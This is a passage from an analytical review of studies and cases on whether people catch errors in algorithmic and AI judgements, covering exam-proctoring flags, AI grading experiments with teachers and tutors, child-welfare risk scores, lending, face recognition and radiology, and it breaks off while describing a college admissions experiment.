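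The search produced 38 possible cases. The school's conduct committee removed some because a professor had told students to use Canvas, and eventually accused 17 students. It dismissed seven of those cases and punished the other ten students. NHPR's *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students* reports that the committee recommended expelling three of them, while the others faced penalties such as suspension or failed courses. In June 2021 the dean dismissed all the charges.

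The logs recorded real activity, but a person did not necessarily cause it. Students often left dozens of Canvas pages open on devices they weren't using, and The New York Times found that such pages could generate activity without anyone using them. The digital-rights group EFF, which had taken the students' side, reached the same conclusion. It added that many entries were for material irrelevant to the exam, which is easier to explain by automatic refreshing than by cheating. EFF also quoted a warning in Canvas's documentation against using the data in isolation for "high-stakes analysis involving examining single users or small samples".

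Searching so many exams made coincidental matches likely. If automatic activity matched the pattern in only 1% of 3,000 exams, staff would have found 30 suspicious exams even if nobody had cheated. Dartmouth said that its analysis had discounted automatic activity and that a consulting firm had validated the analysis. A direct test would be to leave logged-in devices untouched and see whether Canvas records the same pattern.

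The accused students could not easily challenge this interpretation. According to documents that The New York Times reviewed, they did not receive complete logs, the wording of the exam questions or the time spent on each page. They also did not learn whether Canvas had marked the activity as automatic. Several said they had less than 48 hours to respond.

Nine of the ten punished students had pleaded guilty, but their pleas may not reliably supply the missing reference standard. One of them, Sirey Zhang, said that he had not cheated and had admitted it only because the student affairs office suggested this would bring a better outcome. The dean denied that the office had advised students who maintained their innocence to plead guilty.

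The dismissals don't prove that all 17 students were innocent. In at least one case, administrators accepted that automatic processes had probably created the data. When the dean dismissed the final ten cases, he cited "further review" and new information from the platform's supplier but didn't publish a finding on each student. *Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students* (2021) quotes experts who thought that some students might have cheated but that the data could not show which ones.

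### Video flags at the California bar exam

The same problem occurred at a larger scale in California's October 2020 bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The State Bar held it online for the first time, and software recorded candidates on video. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* gives the number of people at each stage.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
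|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | |
| Had videos flagged for review | 3,190 | 36% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 14% |
| Had the notice affirmed by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 11% |

ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* adds that the bar had not affirmed 376 of the notices. With the 47 affirmed and six pending, that makes 429, so the published figures do not account for three notices.

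The software was not necessarily wrong about the 3,143 of 3,190 people (nearly 99%) whose cases were dropped. The bar affirmed a notice only if staff found "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation, so some of the dropped cases may have been real violations that staff couldn't prove. Other flags may have correctly identified something in the video that wasn't cheating. Notices cited candidates whose eyes were out of the camera's view or whose audio had failed. Reginald Dulaney received one for using an electronic device, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*. His laptop had crashed during the first essay, and he said he had been on the phone to technical support.

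Accounts also conflict on how much people reviewed, and when. Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* describes a check by a human proctor, a review by the bar before it sent a notice, and a closer review afterwards. Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the candidates, said the bar had sent notices without anyone reviewing the flagged files. If she is right, human reviewers did not cause the drop from 3,190 to 432.

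New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, or 0.25%, while California sent notices to 4.8%. Differences in cheating are unlikely to explain a nineteenfold gap, and each state set its own rules and standards of review. These figures don't measure how many of California's 5,730 unflagged candidates cheated.

### Predicting who might cheat

In *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (September 2026), Akçapınar tried to identify students at risk of cheating with AI before they had done anything wrong. He used data from the first eight weeks of a programming course at a Turkish university, such as page views, assignment submissions and days spent watching course videos, to predict how 52 first-year students would behave in the final exam.

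He had no confirmed cases of cheating, so he based his labels on three actions that the exam rules prohibited and the exam software recorded: copying a question or answer option, switching to another window, and right-clicking. Students who did any of these on at least five of the 25 questions counted as high-risk, which gave 23 high-risk and 29 low-risk students. The groups were clearly separate, since 25 of the low-risk students did none of these things and the other four did them on only one or two questions.

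The best model matched the label for 38 of the 52 students (73%). Labelling everyone low-risk would have matched 56%. The model marked 19 students as high-risk, of whom 14 had that label, and missed nine other high-risk students. On average, the high-risk students had about half as many page views and submissions on the platform as the low-risk students.

The model's 74% precision measures how often its flags match the label, not how often flagged students cheated. Thirteen of the 23 high-risk students scored 80 or more in the exam and none of the low-risk students did, which is consistent with some high-risk students having had help. Akçapınar calls this indirect support and says a prediction is not evidence of misconduct.

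Precision would also fall sharply where fewer students deserve the label. If 5% of 1,000 students deserved it, the same error rates would give about 30 correct flags and 164 wrong ones, a precision of 16%.

A teacher who receives such a flag in week eight can't check whether it is right, because the exam hasn't taken place. She can check the activity data, but that only confirms that the student has been less active. Akçapınar recommends using the score for reminders, academic support and guidance on acceptable AI use, and keeping it out of grades and misconduct records. He also wants instructors to review each flag in context and students to have a way to question how the school interpreted their data.

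## Do teachers correct a wrong algorithmic score?

In an experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers removed on average only about a third to a half of the error in a wrong mark, whether they believed the mark came from a colleague or an algorithm. When the mark was too low, they left more of the error in place if they believed an algorithm had given it.

### One exercise and one wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran the experiment as an online survey and published it in the journal PNAS Nexus in June. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, and a first grader had given the work 5 out of 10. The survey software chose at random whether to describe this grader as a colleague or as an algorithmic grading system. It also chose the direction of the error:

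- In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8.
- In the lenient version, one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2.

The teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers invented the wrong marks but checked that ChatGPT-4o made similar mistakes when grading such exercises.

The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", their term for the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the score of 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who worked out the fair mark from the checklist had a gap of 0.

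| | Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | Lenient mark (fair mark 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Average gap, colleague label | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Average gap, algorithm label | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Adjusted difference | 0.300 | −0.108 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.104 to 0.496 | −0.627 to 0.412 |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.685 |

For harsh marks, Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap under the algorithm label after adjusting for factors including each teacher's county, subject, age, experience and generosity in an earlier exercise. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.200 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference.

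### How much of the error did teachers correct?

Teachers on average stopped well short of the fair mark, even though the answers had already been checked for them. The wrong mark mattered more than its supposed source. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points from the fair one, and the algorithm label added 0.3 points to that gap.

The teachers may have anchored on the 5, starting from it and adjusting too little. Some may also have had their own reasons for a different mark, such as giving credit for effort or weighting some answers more heavily. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group of teachers marked the exercise without first seeing the 5.

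An average gap also doesn't show how many teachers caught the error. The gap would be 1.5 points if half the teachers gave the fair mark and the other half left the 5 alone, but also if every teacher moved the mark by 1.5 points. The catch rate would be 50% in the first case, while in the second every teacher would have noticed something wrong but none would have fully corrected it. Goulas and colleagues report that marks clustered at "the benchmark grade", which they take as a sign of anchoring. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the benchmark is the fair mark, so a cluster there would consist of teachers who had corrected the error completely. The researchers have deposited the anonymised data in a public archive, so others could count how many teachers corrected the mark fully, partly or not at all.

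### Harsh and lenient errors

Goulas and colleagues write that teachers "fully close the gap" when an algorithm's mark is too generous. The average gap in that group was 1.813 points, so this can be true only of the difference between the two labels. Under both labels, lenient marks stayed further from the fair mark than harsh ones did.

That doesn't mean teachers are worse at noticing generous mistakes. Silicon Canals points out in a commentary on the study that a general habit of marking upwards would bring a harsh mark closer to 8 but keep a lenient one away from 2. Suppose a teacher moves the 5 by 1.5 points towards the fair mark and then adds half a point for effort. She gives 7 in the harsh version, 1 point from the fair mark, and 4 in the lenient version, 2 points from it, although she treated both errors alike.

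Calling the grader an algorithm widened the gap for harsh marks but did not detectably widen it for lenient ones, an asymmetry the experiment was designed to find. The evidence that the two effects differ is weaker than the evidence for the harsh effect alone. The confidence interval for lenient marks includes an increase of 0.3 points, the same as for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues tested the difference directly in a model that combined both versions and found it statistically significant. But a rough calculation from the two published intervals, treating the estimates as independent, puts the difference at 0.41 points, with an interval that includes zero (about −0.15 to 0.96). The significant result therefore seems to depend on how the combined model was set up, and the asymmetry needs to be replicated.

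The public part of the study's registration doesn't mention the asymmetry either. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to study 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and measure how close each teacher's mark came to the first grader's. They didn't list harsh and lenient versions or a fair mark, though the non-public part may include these details. If the researchers added the split later, they gave themselves two chances to find an effect instead of one. The harsh result would remain statistically significant after correcting for this, because doubling its p-value gives only 0.006.

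### Did teachers think the algorithm was more competent?

After entering their mark, teachers rated the initial grader's ability, intent, fairness, sense of responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the mark, each on a scale from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues use these ratings to argue that teachers let the harsh algorithm's mark stand because they saw the algorithm as competent and accountable.

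Their method, mediation analysis, divides the effect of the label into a part that runs through a rating and a part that doesn't. The first part is a product:

effect through ability = (change in the ability rating caused by the algorithm label) × (change in the gap for each extra point of rated ability)

For harsh marks, this product was 0.218 points, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300. For responsibility, it was 0.143 points, or about 47%. The two shares total more than 100% because the researchers calculated each path separately and the ratings overlap heavily. Teachers who rated a grader well on one quality tended to rate it well on the others, so the analysis can't easily separate ability from a generally good opinion of the grader.

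The larger problem is the sign of the product. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both versions, so the first term should be negative. For the product to be positive, the second term must be negative too. That would mean that teachers who thought the grader more able ended up closer to the fair mark, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. Goulas and colleagues point out that the algorithm's deficit in ability was smaller for harsh marks than for lenient ones, but the analysis compares the two labels within the harsh version, so this doesn't solve the problem. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics could conceivably have reversed the sign of the first term, but otherwise the ratings are inconsistent with the explanation.

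The order of the questions also allows another explanation. The researchers asked for the ratings after the mark to keep the ratings from influencing it, so the mark may have influenced the ratings. As Silicon Canals notes, a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to think well of whoever gave it. Goulas and colleagues themselves call the mediation results suggestive.

The teachers were not enthusiastic about algorithmic grading. At the end of the survey, their average belief that AI can grade fairly was 0.03 on the same scale, and their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03. Most of those who explained their reservations mentioned moral concerns or students' circumstances. One asked, "Can AI perceive special circumstances, such as a student's absence due to illness?" Correcting the harsh mark in the experiment required no such knowledge, and the teachers' doubts about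 AI didn't lead them to correct it more.

Teachers rated the algorithm lower than the colleague and deferred to it more only when its mark was harsh. The title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is therefore misleading.

### Which teachers deferred most?

The algorithm label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.463 points among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 among humanities teachers and 0.486 among those who rated their technological skills highly. The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. No group showed a detectable effect for lenient marks.

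Megalokonomou told Monash University that the people promoting AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". The experiment supports this only weakly. An effect that is statistically significant in one group but not in another may still be similar in size in both, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences between groups because some of the confidence intervals overlap. The survey also asked teachers to rate their own technological skill instead of testing it, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

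### What a single wrong mark can't show

Every algorithmic mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure how often teachers override correct marks or what they gain by deferring to an algorithm that is mostly right.

The task was in some ways easier than ordinary marking, because the checklist left no doubt about which answers were correct and the median teacher finished the whole survey in about seven minutes. Real marking involves ambiguous answers and fatigue, which Goulas and colleagues say could make teachers either rely more on the algorithm or trust their own judgement more. But the survey may also have encouraged carelessness, since no real student was affected and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Each teacher marked only one exercise, so the results don't show whether teachers learn to distrust an algorithm that keeps making mistakes,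 or stop checking one that is usually right.

The size of the error never varied either. Teachers might miss a 7 for work worth 8 more often than they missed a 5, and they might pay more attention to a mark close to the pass line. The teachers in the sample were also older and better qualified than Greek teachers as a whole.

### Tutors who overruled a mostly correct AI

A different problem appears when the algorithm is usually right. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is sincere and specific, and credits the student's effort rather than talent, so "Good job" alone would fail. All participants first completed a short training module.

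Participants judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. In one condition they had no help, and in the other four they saw GPT-4's verdict, either alone, with a written reason, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. GPT-4 was about 88% accurate on the researchers' full set of responses, but the researchers chose the cases so that its verdict was right on 16 of every 20. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist decided the right answers.

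Chen and colleagues report how often participants were wrong when the AI was wrong ("over-reliance") and how often they were wrong when it was right ("under-reliance"). Because there were only two possible answers, the catch rate is 100% minus the over-reliance rate, and the wrongful override rate equals the under-reliance rate.

| | Tutors: catch rate | Tutors: wrongful override rate | Tutors: accuracy | Non-tutors: catch rate | Non-tutors: wrongful override rate | Non-tutors: accuracy |
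|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict only | 34.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% | 24.5% | 13.4% | 74.2% |
| With written reason | 25.0% | 15.6% | 72.6% | 20.3% | 11.5% | 74.8% |
| With highlighting | 34.6% | 20.2% | 70.7% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 76.2% |
| With both | 28.2% | 16.0% | 72.9% | 16.1% | 8.3% | 76.8% |

Without the AI's help, tutors were 69.6% accurate and non-tutors 71.4%. Both groups did somewhat better with the AI, but in every condition they were less accurate than the AI alone, which was 80% accurate. A participant who accepted every AI verdict without checking it would have been more accurate than the average of either group, but would have caught none of the AI's errors.

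The AI's mistakes also misled tutors who might otherwise have answered correctly. On the cases the AI got wrong, tutors gave the right answer 48.4% of the time when unaided and 34.0% of the time when they saw its verdict.

Tutors caught more of the AI's errors than non-tutors did, but they also overturned more of its correct verdicts. With an AI that was right four times out of five, the second difference mattered more. If *w* is the share of verdicts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *o* the wrongful override rate, review improves accuracy only when

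*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *o*

When shown only the AI's verdict, tutors would have been more accurate than the AI if more than about 38% of its verdicts had been wrong. For non-tutors, the threshold was about 35%. Tutors would have been more accurate than non-tutors if more than about 43% of verdicts had been wrong. An at-risk list in which half the flags are wrong would exceed all three thresholds, but people would probably change how often they overruled the AI if it were wrong that often.

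The written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, which significantly lowered both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. Highlighting had no significant effect on either rate, and neither format significantly changed accuracy. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on a case when they saw only the verdict, and 10 to 12 seconds when they also saw an explanation.

Chen and colleagues interpret the results as a difference between experts and novices, but the comparison is weak evidence about expertise. The tutors were no better than the non-tutors at judging praise without help, so their training had given them no measurable advantage. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 versus 39, and the researchers recruited the two groups differently. The non-tutors' accuracy rose more with the AI, but the difference between the groups' gains could easily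 have arisen by chance.

The tutors' readiness to overrule the AI doesn't contradict the Greek teachers' deference, because the two studies were designed differently. Goulas et al. compared an algorithm with a colleague and used only wrong marks. Chen et al. had no colleague for comparison, and most of the AI's verdicts in their study were right. The same reviewer could easily leave a harsh algorithmic mark partly uncorrected and also overturn a sound verdict.

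### Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos

Seeded cases let researchers measure both kinds of mistake. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used them in an experiment where 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, reviewed an AI's scores for 12 teaching videos. The AI scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters first scored the videos themselves. They then saw the AI's score and its reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them that some scores were deliberately wrong.

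Twenty-six of these planted errors were usable, and each differed from the AI's original score by at least two points. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the rater disagreed with the planted score.

| | Share of raters' judgements that disagreed |
|---|---|
| Score too high (9 errors) | 51% |
| Score too low (17 errors) | 40% |
| All planted errors | 44% |
| Correct AI scores | 10% |

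Raters caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. On a five-point scale, a four-point error means that the AI gave the lowest possible score to something that deserved the highest, or the reverse.

Raters missed scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high, which resembles the Greek result. But the direction of the error may not be the cause, because there were few errors of each kind, they involved different videos and criteria, and no rater saw the same scores attributed to a person.

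Raters rarely changed their score when they disagreed with the AI. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. A low revision rate is less worrying here than in the Greek experiment. These raters had scored the video before seeing the AI's score, so keeping their own score usually meant that the error had not affected them.

The catch rate probably overstates how well raters catch real mistakes, because Dong and colleagues removed eight planted errors that were unclear or needed outside knowledge to detect. Real mistakes aren't filtered this way. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in a later phase than the one in which it happens. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI identified the mistake. One rater commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge. A rater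 like that also could not have caught the AI wrongly objecting to a correct explanation.

The reference standard was also imperfect. A single researcher decided the correct scores after reading both the raters' and the AI's comments, which may have biased those scores towards the AI's.

### Teaching assistants in a real course

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes a University of Michigan trial that recorded what reviewers did with AI judgements on real students' essays. The trial took place in a 2025 economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants.

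For one of the two assignments, each assistant used a tool in which GPT-4o judged whether an essay met each point of the marking guide. The assistant could reverse any judgement with a click.

According to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), 88.7% of the AI's judgements matched the assistants' final ones, so the assistants changed about 11%. In a separate test of the AI, an expert judged 60 randomly chosen essays on 35 points each. The AI agreed with the expert 84.6% of the time, which suggests that about 15% of its judgements were wrong.

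The two figures are close, but they don't show whether the assistants changed the judgements that were wrong. If the expert was always right and the sample was typical, the catch rate could be anywhere from zero, if every change overturned a correct judgement, to about 73%, if every change corrected an error. In the first case, the wrongful override rate would be about 13%.

The researchers cite the 88.7% match as support for using the AI to score essays. But the assistants had seen the AI's judgement before settling on their own, so their agreement is not an independent check. The tool left the feedback boxes empty to discourage assistants from relying too much on the AI, but it filled in the judgement of whether each point was met.

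### Experiments that include correct scores

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), who ran the Greek study, have registered a larger test, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, that could measure both rates for teachers. They planned to have about 1,500 schoolteachers grade several short pieces of work each. For each piece, the teacher would see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI grades would be right and others wrong. The pieces graded without an AI grade would also show how far teachers' marks stray from the fair one with no AI grade to anchor them, which the first experiment could not do. The registration, last updated in October 2025, lists no results.

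Two more studies were registered in 2026. *Teacher Biases and AI* (AEA RCT Registry) describes an experiment in which teachers mark a real student's script with access to an AI chatbot. In *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) plan to vary how strict an AI's recommended grades are in surveys that accompany an eight-week training programme for teachers.

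## Do reviewers catch algorithmic errors outside schools?

Outside schools, reviewers have caught a model's errors in some studies and added errors in others. Child-welfare staff, loan reviewers and people comparing faces improved on a model in some way. People who checked welfare decisions or predictions of maths scores did worse than the model would have done alone. Results are mixed for radiologists and college admissions officers. Several of these studies followed staff working on real cases, which few studies of teachers have done.

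### Where review helped

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends it for investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from public records on the family. A technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers were sometimes shown the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores. They recalculated what each score should have been and counted the score shown as wrong if it differed. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right.

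The study covers 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 in which workers could choose whether to screen the family in. Among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If they had only followed the score, the two rates would have been the same. Among families whose recalculated score put them in the highest-risk group, workers screened in about the same share regardless of the score shown, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

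Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The software labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if a child's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, though a worker could close the report with a supervisor's approval. Workers closed 43% of the reports that carried this label by mistake, only nine percentage points more than the 34% they closed among all reports with the label. Below the top scores, workers treated inflated scores much like correct ones.

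Workers could notice the errors because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the history that the fault had turned into zeros. They had also made these decisions without a score before August 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience both helped, but they were studying past decisions and couldn't vary either.

An "error" in this study is a mistake in the calculation. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and the study doesn't show how often workers caught that kind of mistake. But the later investigations suggest the workers' judgement was sound. Of the screened-in reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose shown score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

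The recalculation may make the workers look more perceptive than they were. Some scores differed because the records had changed as a case developed, for example when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator. If investigations added such information, families that workers had screened in would more often have a recalculated score above the shown one. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have affected scores less than the fault did.

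Outcomes are easier to observe in lending, because a borrower either repays or defaults. LendingClub, a US platform that matched borrowers with individual lenders, set interest rates by algorithm and had people verify some borrowers, including a random selection. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses the platform's data from 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical credit profiles. Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates. The amount reviewers added to the rate also predicted who would default, beyond what the algorithm's own rate predicted.

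A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, so the reviewers could have caused some of the defaults they seemed to foresee. Woo and colleagues tried to separate the reviewers' foresight from the effect of higher rates by using a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding, which affected loans for reasons unrelated to any one borrower. They conclude that most of the link between higher rates and defaults reflects risks the reviewers had recognised. Caution may still explain part of the rate increases, since a reviewer may fear blame for a default more than for overcharging a safe borrower. There is no catch rate because nobody knows the right interest rate for an individual loan.

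Verification involved more than rereading the application, which casts doubt on Woo and colleagues' argument that reviewers saw the same information as the algorithm and used it differently. PBS's *How to rate the risks of peer to peer lending* quotes a LendingClub disclosure about borrowers the company asked to prove their income or employment from April to December 2012. About 60% gave satisfactory proof and 10% withdrew. LendingClub removed the loan requests of the remaining 30%, who did not respond in full or whose evidence did not support their claims. Reviewers who saw pay records probably had information that the algorithm lacked. The platform also appears to have required verification for some borrowers. If the comparison includes them, whatever triggered the requirement could partly explain both the higher rates and the defaults.

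In face recognition, researchers can know whether a match is wrong. The software compares two photographs, gives them a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a declared match between two different people. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge pairs of faces chosen with four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer saw nine pairs showing different people and three showing the same person on different days. The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale of certainty, and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as rejecting the match.

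The researchers grouped the false positives by the strictest threshold each one passed. The easiest group passed when the software was set to allow one false match per 1,000 pairs of different people, but not one per 10,000. The hardest group still passed at one per 100,000, but not at one per million. Volunteers mistakenly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the easiest group and 21% in the hardest.

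Stricter settings have this effect because they remove the least similar false matches first, and the pairs that remain tend to look alike to people as well as to the software. The table applies the study's rates to 10 million comparisons between different people. The study's measures of sensitivity imply that volunteers accepted about 10% of the middle group, and the table assumes they would accept 21% of the few pairs above the hardest group.

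| Software's false match setting | False matches | Caught by reviewers | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% | about 880 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 89% | about 110 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 79% | about 21 |

Reviewers catch the smallest share of errors at the strictest setting, but that setting still leaves by far the fewest errors. An agency that measures its reviewers at a loose setting and assumes they will do as well at a strict one would expect about nine of every 100 errors to remain, when 21 would. The share of false matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled at the strictest setting, although Edakoth and colleagues write that detection rates "dropped by more than half".

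Volunteers caught 79% of the false matches but also rejected 33% of the true ones. At those rates, review would make the overall results more accurate only if more than about 29% of the software's declared matches were wrong. The study used the true matches with the lowest similarity scores, so reviewers would probably reject fewer in ordinary use. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Rejecting a true match at an airport may mean a second look at a passport, while accepting a false one in a police investigation can lead to a wrongful arrest.

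The choice of algorithm also seemed to matter. In the hardest group, the sensitivity figures imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the four algorithms and 29% from another, although all four were similarly accurate. But each algorithm supplied only three pairs to each group, so a few unusually similar faces could account for much of the gap.

These volunteers never saw the software's decision, so it couldn't influence them. Staff who know that a machine has declared a match may accept more false matches. But trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers, and the researchers had picked the most similar pairs in each group.

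### Where review failed or did harm

Reviewers' own views, as well as their knowledge, can affect their decisions. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences*, by Dores-Cruz and colleagues, reports three experiments modelled on welfare decisions, in which locals and immigrants were candidates for financial support. The 5,798 participants each reviewed an average of 20 decisions by an algorithm, 115,960 in all. An error was a wrong decision about support, whether the algorithm or the reviewer made it.

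Human oversight did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors and may have made them worse. Reviewers' political preferences affected which kinds of mistakes they made. Reviewers made fewer errors when the researchers rewarded accuracy or gave clearer instructions, but still more than the algorithm.

Reviewers with the same overall error rate can differ in whom their mistakes affect. Suppose two reviewers each make ten mistakes in 100 cases, but one wrongly refuses ten immigrants and the other wrongly refuses five immigrants and five locals. An organisation that checked only the overall error rate would miss this difference.

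*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a smaller loss of accuracy in a task closer to school. In the study, 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, predicted US high-school students' percentiles in a national maths test, meaning the percentage of test-takers each student had outperformed. Participants saw nine facts about each student, including race, family income and education level, favourite subject and the number of friends who weren't going to college.

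For each set of five students, participants chose to receive recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers selected human recommendations that were within two percentiles of the model's. One group of participants had to submit the recommendations unchanged. The other group could adjust them, but the researchers sometimes gave this group recommendations from the source they had not chosen. The researchers measured error as the distance between the submitted prediction and the student's real percentile.

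| | Had to accept the recommendation | Could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 108 | 184 |
| Chose the model over a person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in own predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Participants were more willing to use the model and felt more confident when they could change its output, but their predictions were slightly worse. The difference was only 0.6 percentiles and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). This could still be a problem for a school if staff adopt a model because they expect to correct it and then trust the results too much.

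Participants who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them, so they weren't simply approving them. But they were slightly less likely to adjust recommendations that were off by 26 percentiles or more (60%) than better ones (64%). Their changes were also smaller for the large errors, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the smaller ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an "emergency brake".

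The study's design gave reviewers little chance to spot the model's large errors. They had the same nine facts about each student as the model. A large error usually meant that a student had done much better or worse than students with that profile normally do, and nothing on the screen showed this. A teacher might have known that the student had excellent maths marks or had stopped coming to class, but participants had never met the students and got no feedback on their predictions.

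Participants corrected large errors less whether they thought the recommendation came from a person or a model, so the pattern was not specific to algorithms. In their summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova write that participants were less likely to adjust the model's recommendations. In the full results, participants were equally likely to adjust either kind, but made slightly smaller changes to the model's.

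Outside the laboratory, a low override rate can limit the share of errors that reviewers could be catching. Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites figures showing that staff agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. If the system marked 10% of inmates as likely to reoffend, about 8.2% of all assessments would be false positives. Staff change only 3.2% of assessments, so they could catch at most 39% of these false positives, even if every change was correct. They also have to decide before anyone knows whether the inmate will reoffend.

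### Where the results were mixed

Radiologists often have information about a patient that an image-reading model lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps them work with AI. They hired 180 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition without access to the history.

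The researchers used several designs to compare different radiologists with each other and the same radiologist given different information. In one design, each radiologist assessed the same 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they were less likely to remember their earlier answers.

Access to the clinical history improved radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions. They did better when those predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain. The predictions also helped in cases where the radiologists were uncertain and did harm where the radiologists were already certain.

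Agarwal and colleagues trace the disappointing result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI look at the same patient's X-ray and each put the chance of disease at 70%. If their evidence were independent, the two opinions together would justify about 84%. If both have noticed the same shadow on the lung, the AI's agreement adds little, and the chance stays close to 70%. A teacher who counts a student's absences again after the model has used them makes much the same mistake.

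The radiologists also took longer when they had the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless people can learn to combine the two kinds of information better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it. The paper's revised 2025 abstract keeps this conclusion. Following this advice would mean sorting cases before the review instead of showing every reviewer the model's answer.

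Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so it was hard to decide which diagnoses were right. Five experienced radiologists from Mount Sinai Hospital assessed every patient, and the researchers treated a condition as present if the average probability the five gave it was above 50%. These experts had the clinical history as well as the X-ray, so participants who also had the history may have agreed with them more partly because they shared the same information. The study measured overall diagnostic quality, so it doesn't show how often the history helped a radiologist catch a wrong AI prediction.

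College admissions has no panel to decide who was right, so Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether an applicant's result depended on which of two models had scored her. They ran the experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Both models predicted whether the university would admit an applicant and were about equally accurate, but one was trained on data from a single earlier year and the other on data from two. Admissions officers saw one score from 1 to 10, taken from one of the two models at random.

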